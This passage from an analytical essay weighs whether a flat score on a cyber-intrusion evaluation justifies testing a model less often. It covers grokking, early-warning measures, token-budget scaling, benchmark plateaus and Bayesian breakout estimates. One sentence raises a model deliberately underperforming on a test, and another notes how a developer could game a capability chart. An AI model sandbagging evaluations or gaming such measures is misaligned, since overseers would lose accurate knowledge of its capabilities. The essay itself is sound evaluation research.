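where *L* is the solution's loss per example. Suppose a crude solution has a loss of 0.10 and a *λ* of 10, and a better one has a loss of 0.05 and a *λ* of 40. The crude solution wins until there are about 5,100 examples, and then the better one takes over. Both solutions are available all along, and the learner switches because the balance between accuracy and simplicity changes. Real networks learn by small updates and need not follow this rule.

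*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked *λ* as small transformers trained. One of them, a language model with about 3 million parameters, learned which tokens follow each other, then learned longer phrases, and then built in two stages a mechanism for continuing repeated sequences. Changes in *λ* marked the boundaries between these stages, some of which did not show in the loss. The paper calls its evidence preliminary.

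So far, *λ* has been more useful for describing a run afterwards than for predicting what comes next. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) calls measuring it "extremely non-trivial" and relies on an estimate from random sampling. The theory behind that estimate assumes the weights have settled at a point where the loss is locally level, which is generally untrue in the middle of training. Even a perfect measurement would show only that something in the model had changed. In the invented run, the developer still would not know whether the model had got better at breaking into computer networks or at formatting its commands.

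Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, found advance warning of grokking in a measure called the commutator defect. To compute it, Xu updates the network on two batches of training examples, one after the other, then repeats the updates from the same starting point in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two results, adjusted for the size of the updates, and is zero if the order makes no difference. It rose before grokking in all 15 grokking runs on a bracket-matching task, and in the 11 runs on a command-translation task where Xu could detect a rise. Changes to training that increased the defect made grokking happen sooner on both tasks but had no effect on modular arithmetic.

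In slow runs, the rise came 90–97% of the total waiting time before the jump. That sounds impressive, but an alarm that sounds in the first tenth of the wait says very little about when the wait will end. Xu's formula for the command task is

lead time = 0.149 × (steps until grokking)^1.18

For any run that takes more than about 39,000 steps to grok, this gives an impossible lead time, longer than the whole wait. One run took about 115,000 steps. These counts also include only runs that grokked, so they don't show how often the alarm would sound in runs that never grok.

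### A forecast with false alarms counted

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) focuses on false alarms. Howe fixed the forecasting rules before collecting the data and included runs in which the ability could not appear.

The main experiment was about copying. A language model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text and now sees "A" again should predict "B". Transformers do this with a mechanism called an induction head, which builds on a simpler mechanism that looks at the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with the same settings but different random starts. The copying ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The simpler mechanism formed first, typically 975 steps earlier, and its timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the 30 networks would learn to copy. A rule based on training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only about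 50 steps' notice.

Howe then froze the rule and tested it on new networks. It predicted the right interval for all 10 wider networks and for 9 of the 10 networks trained on a different artificial language, with no false alarms.

The rule failed in a language that Howe had designed to make it fail. In that language, attending to the previous token was useful for a reason other than copying, so the simpler mechanism formed even in runs where copying was impossible. The rule raised a false alarm in all ten of those runs. A stricter rule, which also required a slight improvement in copying itself, raised no false alarms and gave 1,900 steps' notice. Howe had to know what the mechanism was for to design both the language and the stricter rule.

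The amount of notice also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, more than doubled the notice. Across 80 runs, the ability usually appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm sounded. If the same ratio held in a three-month run, an alarm on day 76 would give two weeks' notice. Nobody has shown that the ratio holds for more complicated skills.

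Howe's results for grokking were worse. A measure that needed no knowledge of the task seemed at first to give 34,200 steps' notice, but it raised false alarms in a fresh test. On one set of arithmetic runs, no method could keep false alarms to 5%. Some networks that never generalised showed more internal "progress" than successful networks did before their jumps. Changes inside a network during a plateau are therefore not enough evidence that its score will rise.

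For the invented run, nobody knows which internal mechanism comes before skill at breaking into networks. The developer could probe for plausible ingredients of that skill, such as keeping track of which machine holds the file. If these become easier to detect while the success rate stays at 12%, the developer has good reason to keep testing often. Even if they don't, the model may be developing an ingredient the developer hasn't thought of.

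### Large language models

The networks in the classic grokking experiments trained on the same few thousand examples thousands of times. A language model usually trains on most of its pretraining text about once, so it has little opportunity to memorise a fixed set of examples before it learns anything general. Reinforcement learning is closer to the grokking setup, because developers often reuse the same problems many times. The late jump on the Manufactoria puzzles happened in a run like this, but a shortage of successes to learn from is a more likely cause than grokking.

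Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They examined ten checkpoints and counted a piece of training text as memorised once the model's loss on it had become low and stable. Benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised a lot of text, and the delay was longer for mathematics and coding than for common-sense questions. The timing varied across kinds of text and skills, so the model did not grok all at once.

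The evidence for sudden jumps in this study is weaker than it looks in the graphs. Li and colleagues grouped benchmark questions by when the model's answers became permanently correct. Each group's accuracy therefore has to climb around that point, even if the model is learning one question after another.

Li and colleagues also proposed a progress measure based on routing in OLMoE. The model sends each input through only some of its parts, and the routes for different inputs became more similar after the loss had levelled off. The correlation between this measure and benchmark scores was above 0.92 in absolute value in all four subject areas. But they calculated it from at most ten checkpoints, all taken after the scores had started to rise. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly, and the result doesn't show whether the measure could warn of a rise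 before it starts.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that Li and colleagues fine-tuned every checkpoint before testing it, so the delays may not come from pretraining alone. They tested grammar in much smaller models, with 35 to 130 million parameters. In each test, the model had to give a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one, for example with "this sketch" changed to "this sketches". They divided the tests by whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text.

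On five types of grammar, the models reached 80% accuracy on new phrases 100 to 900 steps later than on phrases they had seen. Random divisions of the same tests did not reproduce the delay. The delay was much smaller than in the original experiment, where the test score lagged by a factor of about 1,000. The five types came from a set of 67. The researchers excluded 19 because the models learned them too early, and another 27 because accuracy never reached 80% in the 2,000 steps of training. The study therefore shows that such delays occur in pretraining, but not how common they are.

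Some of the small-model results partly carry over to real language models. Gopalani and Hu found the same near-identical internal representations in such models, including one with 7 billion parameters, but only in the first few hundred steps of training. Howe found that the previous-token mechanism came before copying in seven sets of public checkpoints from three model families. After 1 billion tokens of training, OLMo-2 had the mechanism but did not yet copy. These mechanisms are simple and appear very early in pretraining. There is no comparable evidence for the complex skills that worry developers, which may depend on many mechanisms.

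### Many jumps in one smooth curve

In Muckatira and colleagues' models, the overall training loss fell smoothly while different types of grammar improved at different times. Naidu and colleagues suggest that averages over many kinds of data may hide abrupt changes in individual skills, and they describe a theory by Eric Michaud and colleagues of how this could happen. In this theory, a language model learns many separate skills, each all at once, starting with the most useful. Skill number *k* is useful in a share of the text proportional to *k*^−(*α*+1). After the model has learned *n* skills, the remaining loss is the sum of the shares for every skill beyond *n*, which is roughly proportional to *n*^−*α*. The total loss therefore follows the familiar smooth power law even though the model learns each skill abruptly.

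A smooth average does not prove the theory, because many skills that each improve gradually would also produce a smooth curve. A developer monitoring only the average therefore can't tell whether individual skills are improving suddenly or gradually. Suppose the developer tracks the average score on 1,000 equally weighted skills, one of which is writing working malicious software. If the model goes from always failing at that skill to always succeeding, the average rises by only 0.1 percentage points, which would be easy to miss. The average could even stay flat if the model got worse at other skills in the same week.

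This also limits how much the smooth scaling curves of large models can reassure a developer. The curves make the total easier to predict, but the developer needs to know about particular skills, and each skill needs its own test.

### Why a long wait is not a sign of a coming jump

Grokking shows that a plateau can precede a sudden improvement, but runs that never improve also plateau. As Xu points out, a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to grok or may never generalise, and the ordinary curves don't show which.

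Published examples make plateaus seem to end more often than they do. Researchers who want to study a jump choose tasks and settings that produce one, as Muckatira and colleagues did when they kept only the types of grammar their models eventually learned. Failures get less attention. For example, Power and colleagues' network never learned *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, and Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or something similar.

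A longer plateau, if anything, makes an eventual jump less likely. Imagine 100 runs that all start flat, of which 30 will eventually jump. After 15 have jumped, 85 are still flat, and only 15 of those will ever jump. That is 18%, down from 30% at the start, and the percentage falls further with each jump.

The chance of a jump in the next week can still rise for a while if similar runs tend to jump at about the same time. All 30 of Howe's ordinary networks learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so anyone who had seen a few of those runs would have been right to expect a jump in another one that was still flat at step 5,600. They would have based that expectation on the earlier runs, not on the length of the plateau. Howe's 15 control networks had not learned to copy by step 5,600 either, and they had no way of learning it.

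## Capability gains that one training curve does not show

A measure taken from inside a network can at best forecast what happens if training continues as before. The argument for testing less often also assumes that no change of recipe, tools or model will raise the score soon (its fourth premise) and that the dangerous capability won't grow independently of the measured one (its fifth). The weekly test in the invented run can't check either premise, because it gives every saved version the same tools and computing time and measures only break-ins.

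### Raising the score of a finished model

Elicitation means bringing out what a trained model can already do. A better prompt can change which approach the model takes. Tools let it carry out an approach and check the result. The choice of tools can make a large difference, as when GPT-5.4 solved 95% of tasks in one scaffold and 51% of the same tasks in another. Fine-tuning on examples of the task can raise a score that was no better than chance, as in Snell and colleagues' experiments. A larger token budget lets the model reason for longer, detect an error and start again.

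The most detailed recent measurements concern the token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that the institute ran alongside Irregular, which also tests AI models for cyber skills. Until late 2025, a larger budget rarely changed the results, because models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a failure. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, and models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

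If the invented model gains three percentage points with each doubling of its token budget, raising that budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would lift its success rate from 12% to about 25% with no further training. This would cost an attacker little, since AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and none cost more than $60.

The token budget also affects the trend across models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cyber task that models complete 80% of the time. For frontier models, the estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since AISI gives the longest task in this suite as 12 hours. For models released over the previous year, the fitted trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which shortens the doubling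 time by more than a third.

AISI finds that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed token budget runs out on the longest tasks first. In one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model reached the end with a budget below 30 million tokens. A developer who kept using a small budget could see successive models level off at the same task length because of that budget, and might wrongly conclude that the models had stopped improving.

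A model may also perform below its ability in a test. METR judged this unlikely for GPT-5 in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), after an AI review of the model's reasoning.

### Where extra computing time stops helping

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger token budgets help outside cybersecurity. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual and replaced old parts of long transcripts with summaries so the models could keep going. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half the attempts they were told whether each answer was correct.

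The table compares the largest budget in common use with the one in the study. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, because the budgets grew by very different factors.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
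| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores were still climbing for all six models when the tokens ran out. Gains there only seem to have run out because the budget grew by less than 40%. On HealthBench, by contrast, more than 600 times the usual budget added almost nothing, and every model levelled off within the usual limit. SWE-Bench Pro scores were also close to flat. Gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied a lot from model to model, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

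AISI suggests that extra computing time helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. The HealthBench results fit this explanation, since models often produced a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The main results don't show this because they are based on the best answer submitted. A doctor using the model would have to recognise the good answer, while an attacker could more easily confirm success, for example by obtaining the file they were trying to steal.

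Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview also levelled off on the 20-hour simulated attack, probably for different reasons. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have lacked the skills to get further, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. McFadyen and colleagues add that their own setup may have caused any of the plateaus they found, and that different tools or a different way of using the tokens might still produce gains.

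Newer models gained more from large budgets. They solved harder tasks, and did so more reliably, but their gains in token efficiency were less consistent. Two generations of model can therefore perform similarly with a small budget and very differently with a large one. The difference was clearest on FrontierMath, where the two oldest models levelled off early and most later ones kept improving.

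Tests at several budgets can show when more spending is no longer worthwhile. AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at small budgets because short runs rarely succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that would fail anyway. The developer could draw this curve for one saved version of the invented model without waiting for another week of training.

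### The pretraining slowdown of late 2024

Some plateau claims have been about the whole field. In November 2024, several news outlets reported that gains from pretraining were shrinking. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Developers had long improved their models by pretraining them with more data and compute. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

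The benefit from pretraining, one part of the training recipe, had flattened. Two months before these reports, OpenAI had already released o1, which used a different recipe. It was the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. A year later, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord agreed that pretraining had stalled and credited reinforcement learning with keeping progress going.

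Ord compares Anthropic's first reasoning model with the ordinary model it was probably built from. With the same number of tokens, the reasoning model was only slightly better. It gained much more from being able to use about 30 times as many tokens productively.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability around when reasoning models arrived in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, puts the recent doubling time of METR's time horizons at about 3.5 months, compared with 7 months on the older trend. Horizons grow about tenfold a year at the recent rate, compared with about threefold at the older one. Both sources warn that the measures rely heavily on programming, and Epoch AI says the same of mathematics.

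The reports may well have been right about pretraining, but anyone who took them as a forecast for AI as a whole was wrong. It is less clear whether pretraining itself recovered. According to 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki disclosed in November 2026 that a key pretraining measure had fallen to 0.732 for an unreleased model. Lower is better on this measure, so pretraining was still producing some improvement. A single value can't show how much compute each further gain now requires.

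Ord also predicted a slowdown in reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's published charts, 100 times as much computing time per answer raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. The same gain from reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times as much training. Developers could afford that increase only because they had started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, ten times as much adds 10%. Once the two cost the same, ten times as much reinforcement learning multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps another jump or two after GPT-5 before further increases became too expensive. *METR Time Horizons* also forecast slower progress in 2026 or 2027.

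A year after Ord's forecast, horizons were still doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to a figure Faisal relays. Ord could still be right about the cause. He expected later gains to come from longer reasoning, which users pay for with every answer, and a horizon chart doesn't distinguish a better-trained model from one that uses more tokens.

### GPT-5 and the reaction of August 2025

When OpenAI released GPT-5, commentators ranging from the University of Edinburgh to the White House's AI adviser claimed that AI had reached a plateau, mostly because the improvement over previous models looked small. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread, gives METR's numbers. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, the previous best model, and 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. At 80% reliability, the figure rose only from 20 minutes to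 25.

These numbers don't show a plateau. OpenAI had released o3 about four months earlier, and a 49% rise in four months is equivalent to doubling every seven months, METR's long-run trend. The people in the thread were comparing GPT-5 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which progress accelerates. One of them pointed out that the best score on a software-engineering benchmark was about 75%, while the scenario had it reaching 85% by the end of the month. Another doubted that any model released in 2025 would have eight times GPT-5's horizon.

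That doubt was reasonable. Even if horizons doubled every three months, which *METR Time Horizons* gives as the trend for 2025 models, a model released at the end of the year would have had a horizon only about three times as long as GPT-5's. The mistake was to go from "slower than *AI 2027*" to "flat". By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours on METR's enlarged suite, though the estimate was very uncertain. In cybersecurity, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and later cut that estimate by about half.

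The Remote Labor Index measured something closer to ordinary work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, two months after the release of GPT-5. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%, which could have supported the view that AI had stalled before becoming economically useful. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% at its high effort setting, more than 16 times as much. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

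That rise came from more than one training run. Over the thirteen months there were new models, new training recipes and probably longer attempts, and the index doesn't show how much each contributed. This hardly matters for premise 4, because a developer who relies on it has to rule out gains from all three.

Training recipes may also be changing faster. According to Mowshowitz's summary of METR's assessment of Anthropic, AI systems doing AI research probably account for most of the recent acceleration there, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR cautions that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

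### Slowdowns that lasted

Two plateau claims that were poor forecasts do not show that such claims usually fail, because people tend to remember the ones that failed. Suppose commentators announce 20 slowdowns, of which ten end within a year and ten last. If people later remember nine that ended, because a striking new model ended each one, but only three that lasted, then 75% of the slowdowns they remember ended within a year, compared with 50% of all 20.

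Lasting plateaus also tend to go unnoticed. Developers have little reason to advertise a test on which their new model does no better than the old one, and researchers drop tests that no longer separate models. Epoch AI could use only benchmarks that cover a wide range of model releases, which limits the skills that anyone can check for an acceleration or a slowdown. The two famous cases also aren't independent, because they came less than a year apart and developers got past both with much the same new methods.

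Some slowdowns have lasted. The best chess engines barely gain rating points when they play each other from fair openings. Scores on HealthBench stayed flat as tokens increased more than 600-fold, even for the newest models in the study. AISI also notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of individual tasks, depending on the test suite, even as average scores rise.

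Other plateaus lasted for a while. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* thought that the length of task models complete with 80% reliability had stagnated after GPT-4, risen quickly when developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier slope after o3. On this reading, the plateau lasted about a year and a half, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to o1's in September 2024. Someone who relaxed their testing six months in because they expected the plateau to continue would have been right for about another year, until the rise began.

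A fairer way to estimate how often plateaus end would be to choose a set of benchmarks in advance, record every one that goes flat, and check each of those a year later. Any still flat would count as plateaus lasting at least a year, not as permanent ones. Nobody seems to have done this for dangerous capabilities. Past cases show that a change of recipe can end a plateau within months, but there is no reliable estimate of how often this happens.

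### Tasks that a program can check, and tasks that need a judge

Any lasting slowdown among today's models may be in work that is hard to grade. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they object that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use easily verified tasks. In their own project, which gives agents long, messy assignments, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' research papers.

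Reinforcement learning may improve some capabilities more than others because a program can immediately reward working code or a correct answer. Newsroom America reports the argument that success is much harder to define for tasks like choosing a research direction, and may take a long time to become apparent. In METR's November 2026 tests, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

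Companies' own figures are uneven too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much coding agents speed up the company's research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). The ratios Naam gives imply that OpenAI's internal figure for 80% success was only about 12 minutes, and he finds that it grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's chart would have predicted.

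There is therefore fairly good evidence for a gap, but weaker evidence that it is growing. One batch of rejected papers is a single measurement, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with better models. The best models have also improved to borderline on METR's evaluation-design task. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose greatly, even though freelance projects take judgement both to do and to grade.

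A gap between two scores can widen in percentage points while narrowing in odds. Suppose models went from 50% to 95% on an automatically graded test while the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which measures performance on freelance work, went from 2.5% to 41.3%. The gap would have widened from about 48 points to 54. But the odds of success would have risen 19-fold on the graded test and 27-fold on the freelance work, so the freelance work would be catching up on that scale.

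Fast progress on coding tests does not prove that a model can run a research programme. A flat score on open-ended work is also poor evidence about skills such as breaking into a computer, where a program can check every attempt.

### How closely dangerous capabilities follow general ones

If dangerous capabilities always rose and fell with general ones, premise 5 would hold, and a developer could track an easy-to-run general benchmark and test for dangerous capabilities only when the score changed. Google relies partly on such a link when it looks at general benchmarks before deciding whether a later version needs a full assessment.

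Over a span of years, general and dangerous capabilities have risen together. AISI reports rising performance in every area it tracks. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 5% of hour-long software tasks, and by 2025 they completed more than 40%. Over a similar period, models progressed from apprentice-level cyber tasks to some that usually require ten years' experience, and they overtook PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Estimates of the rate of progress are also similar. The doubling time for the length of tasks models can complete fell from 7 months to about 3.5 in METR's estimates, which cover mainly software tasks, and from 8 months to 4.7 in AISI's estimates for cyber tasks.

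Part of this agreement arises because the supposedly general score includes many cyber tasks, so it naturally follows a cyber score. *How to game the METR plot* observes that, in one important range of task lengths, most of METR's tasks were security puzzles and machine-learning engineering. That range had only 14 tasks, so a developer who trained specifically on such problems could raise its model's horizon considerably by solving one or two more.

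Years are also the wrong timescale for deciding how often to test. Any two scores that climb from 5% to 50% over three years will correlate strongly, even if one often jumps during a quarter when the other is flat. The developer needs to know how much a dangerous capability can increase in a few months while the general score is flat, and there is much less evidence about that.

The available evidence suggests that dangerous capabilities can grow in ways that a single training curve does not show. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored well above AISI's trend for cyber tasks, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Among the benchmarks in McFadyen and colleagues' study, a larger computing budget raised cyber scores for every model but did not change medical scores, so an average across several fields would understate the gain in cyber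 capability. Results also vary within AI research, where OpenAI's agents were three times as successful at checking training runs as at the hardest inference coding.

It is safest to assume that a dangerous skill will follow general progress in the long run but may run ahead of it in any given quarter. Skill at cyberattacks looks especially likely to run ahead, because an attempt either works or fails, which suits both reinforcement learning and long attempts. Persuading an employee to hand over a password is harder to practise, since a realistic test needs a human target. That may slow the model's progress, but it also means that the invented developer, which automatically scores 100 break-ins a week, has no measurement of this skill.

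## How much a plateau should lower the estimated risk

Three flat months at 12% are evidence, though not conclusive, about what the invented model will be able to do next. The developer should be less worried than after three months of steady improvement. How much less depends on what the developer believed beforehand and on how likely a flat score was under each explanation.

### Weighing the explanations

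Bayes' rule revises the probabilities of competing explanations after a new result. It multiplies the probability each explanation had before the result by the chance of seeing that result if the explanation is true, then rescales the products so they add up to 100%.

The developer considers the four readings of the plateau and a fifth explanation, that the model is still improving as fast as before but has had a run of bad luck. A flat score is very unlikely under the fifth, say 2%. The developer puts the chance of a flat score at 95% if the model has hit a real ceiling, and at 90% if the test hides progress or a delayed transition is coming. The chance is a little lower, 80%, if the defending program is keeping pace, because both sides then have to improve at about the same speed.

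The developer next writes 100 new break-ins, harder than the 12 tasks the model can do but easier than the 88 it can't. Saved versions of the model from the start and end of the plateau attempt them, each against the defender from the same week. The later version does no better. That result had a 20% chance if the old test failed to show progress or the model was still improving, and a 90% chance otherwise.

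| Explanation | Before the plateau | After three flat months | After the new tasks | Chance of a dangerous skill within six months if true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Still climbing | 50% | 2% | 1% | 40% |
| Real ceiling | 20% | 41% | 53% | 2% |
| Test hides progress | 14% | 27% | 8% | 25% |
| Defender keeping pace | 8% | 14% | 18% | 25% |
| Delayed transition | 8% | 16% | 20% | 15% |
| **Overall risk** | **27%** | **14%** | **11%** | |

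All the inputs are invented. With them, the plateau halves the estimated risk, almost entirely by ruling out a steady climb. It hardly helps the developer choose among the other four explanations. Before the plateau, a real ceiling was 2.5 times as likely as a delayed transition, and after it, 2.6 times as likely.

The new tasks separate two of the explanations, because they would probably have revealed any progress that the original test was hiding. Suppose the developer also runs the newest attacker against the defender from three months ago, and it still succeeds only 12% of the time. If that result had a 5% chance of occurring when the defender was keeping pace, the overall risk falls to about 8%. But the probability of a delayed transition has risen from 16% to 24%, because neither test checks for one, so it gains part of the probability that the other explanations lose.

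Harder tests can also reveal differences in capability that easier ones miss. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that GPT-5.5 and the April version of Claude Mythos Preview looked similar partly because many of the benchmarks used to compare them were nearly saturated, but Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result on a safety test should lower the odds that a model is dangerous. If the test exposes 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable ones, a clean result divides those odds by nine. If it wrongly flags 85% of acceptable models, a clean result cuts the odds by only a third. If dangerous models misbehave on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%, 520 clean answers cut the odds by 23%.

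### The chance that the plateau ends

The 15% for a delayed transition was a guess. The simple model below gives a more systematic estimate of the chance that a plateau will end in a breakout, meaning a rapid rise in the score.

1. Suppose breakouts happen at random, at a constant rate of *λ* per month. The chance of none in the next *t* months is e^(−*λt*).
2. Nobody knows *λ*, so the developer spreads probability over its possible values. A Gamma distribution with shape 1 and a scale set by 12 prior months has the density 12e^(−12*λ*). It favours low rates, and the average rate is one breakout per 12 months.
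3. Averaging the chance in step 1 over this distribution gives 12/(12 + *t*). For six months this is 12/18, or 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of a breakout.
4. After *T* flat months, high rates have become less believable, because they would probably have produced a breakout already. Bayes' rule multiplies the density by e^(−*λT*). The result is another Gamma distribution, with 12 + *T* in place of 12.
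5. The chance of a breakout in the next *t* months is therefore *t*/(12 + *T* + *t*).

| Flat months so far | Chance of a breakout in the next six months |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 20% |
| 24 | 14% |
| 60 | 8% |

The prior works as if the developer had already watched 12 flat months, so three more lower the estimate only slightly. Halving the original 33% would take 18 flat months. These percentages are not yet estimates of danger, because a breakout may stop at a harmless level and a dangerous skill may grow while the score stays flat.

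Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, derive this formula without the prior months. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event from the number of past trials, so its answer depends on how long a trial is, and they wanted to fix this. After ten years without an earthquake, the rule gives a 67% chance of another quiet decade if a trial is a decade, but 52% if a trial is a year. Their formula gives 50% whatever the unit. They warn that it can overstate the chance of an event when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. Without the prior months, three flat months would give a 67% chance of a breakout in the next six. Adding the 12 prior months lowers this to 29%.

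But the choice of 12 is a judgement. With three prior months, the six-month chance would start at 67% and fall to 29% after a flat year. With 48, it would start at 11% and fall only to 9%. A commenter on a similar model, in *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, called it "useless" because the probability of success on a "first trial" has no clear meaning. A continuous-time model has no first trial, but the developer still has to choose the prior.

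Past benchmark results give a rough idea of how often a plateau ends in a sharp rise. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) sorted 1,079 curves of record scores by shape. Of these, 460 rose steadily, 378 levelled off and 241 stayed flat or nearly flat before a sharp rise. So 39% of the 619 curves in the last two groups ended in a sharp rise. Some of the 378 may have jumped after the data ended in 2022, and others may have been flat because researchers lost interest. The counts also don't show how long the curves stayed flat before rising, so we can't use them to judge whether 12 months is a good prior.

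The model also assumes that every plateau would end eventually. If we instead allow some probability that a plateau never ends, a long flat record becomes much stronger evidence that the plateau will continue. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, illustrate this with a pattern that has held in all ten cases so far. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance that it will hold in all of the next 11. If we start with even odds that the pattern is a universal law, the chance rises to 96%.

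Suppose the developer's prior is 50% that the present recipe has a permanent ceiling. After a flat year, that rises to 67%, and the six-month chance of a breakout falls from 17% to 7%. The probability of a permanent ceiling rises more if we would otherwise have expected success sooner. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, considered the failure, between 1956 and 2020, to build a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. A 20% prior that this is impossible rose to 21% if the chance of success in the first year was one in 1,000, and to 67% if it was one in ten.

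### Months, compute and new recipes

The breakout model measures time in months, but an AI model learns nothing while training is paused, so compute is probably a better measure for a single run. If the developer uses ten times as much compute per month after a flat year, the next six months equal 60 months of training at the old rate. The chance of a breakout is then 60/(12 + 12 + 60), or 71%, instead of 20%.

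Counting doublings of total compute gives another answer. If the run reached its plateau after one month, the next twelve months at a steady rate of compute contain 3.7 doublings, but the six after that contain only about half a doubling. By this measure, the developer learns less and less from continuing the run at the same speed.

Davidson's forecasts were also sensitive to what counted as a trial. The central estimate of the probability of human-level AI by 2036 was 4% when a trial was a calendar year, 8% when it was based on research effort and 15% when it was based on compute. The last two were higher because Davidson expected research effort and compute to grow quickly.

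Release date can be a better predictor than training compute across different models. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested forecasting methods on 38 past models. Release date gave smaller errors in two of three comparisons, perhaps because newer models benefit from better algorithms as well as more compute. Outsiders often lack the data to forecast from compute anyway. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found that only seven of 62 selected systems had both a public estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon.

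Risk could accumulate with capability rather than with time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assigns risk to each unit of capability gained, and its illustrative scenario places three-quarters of the total risk in the second half of the capability range. Under this approach, a plateau adds no risk, however long it lasts, if capability has really stopped rising. But the developer can't estimate risk this way without knowing whether it has.

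Researchers found hidden progress in networks that grokked, and such progress undermines the assumption of a constant rate. If a breakout requires two internal steps in sequence, each taking six months on average, the chance of a breakout in the first six months is 26%. After a year without a breakout, the chance over the next six months is 51%, because the first step has probably happened by then.

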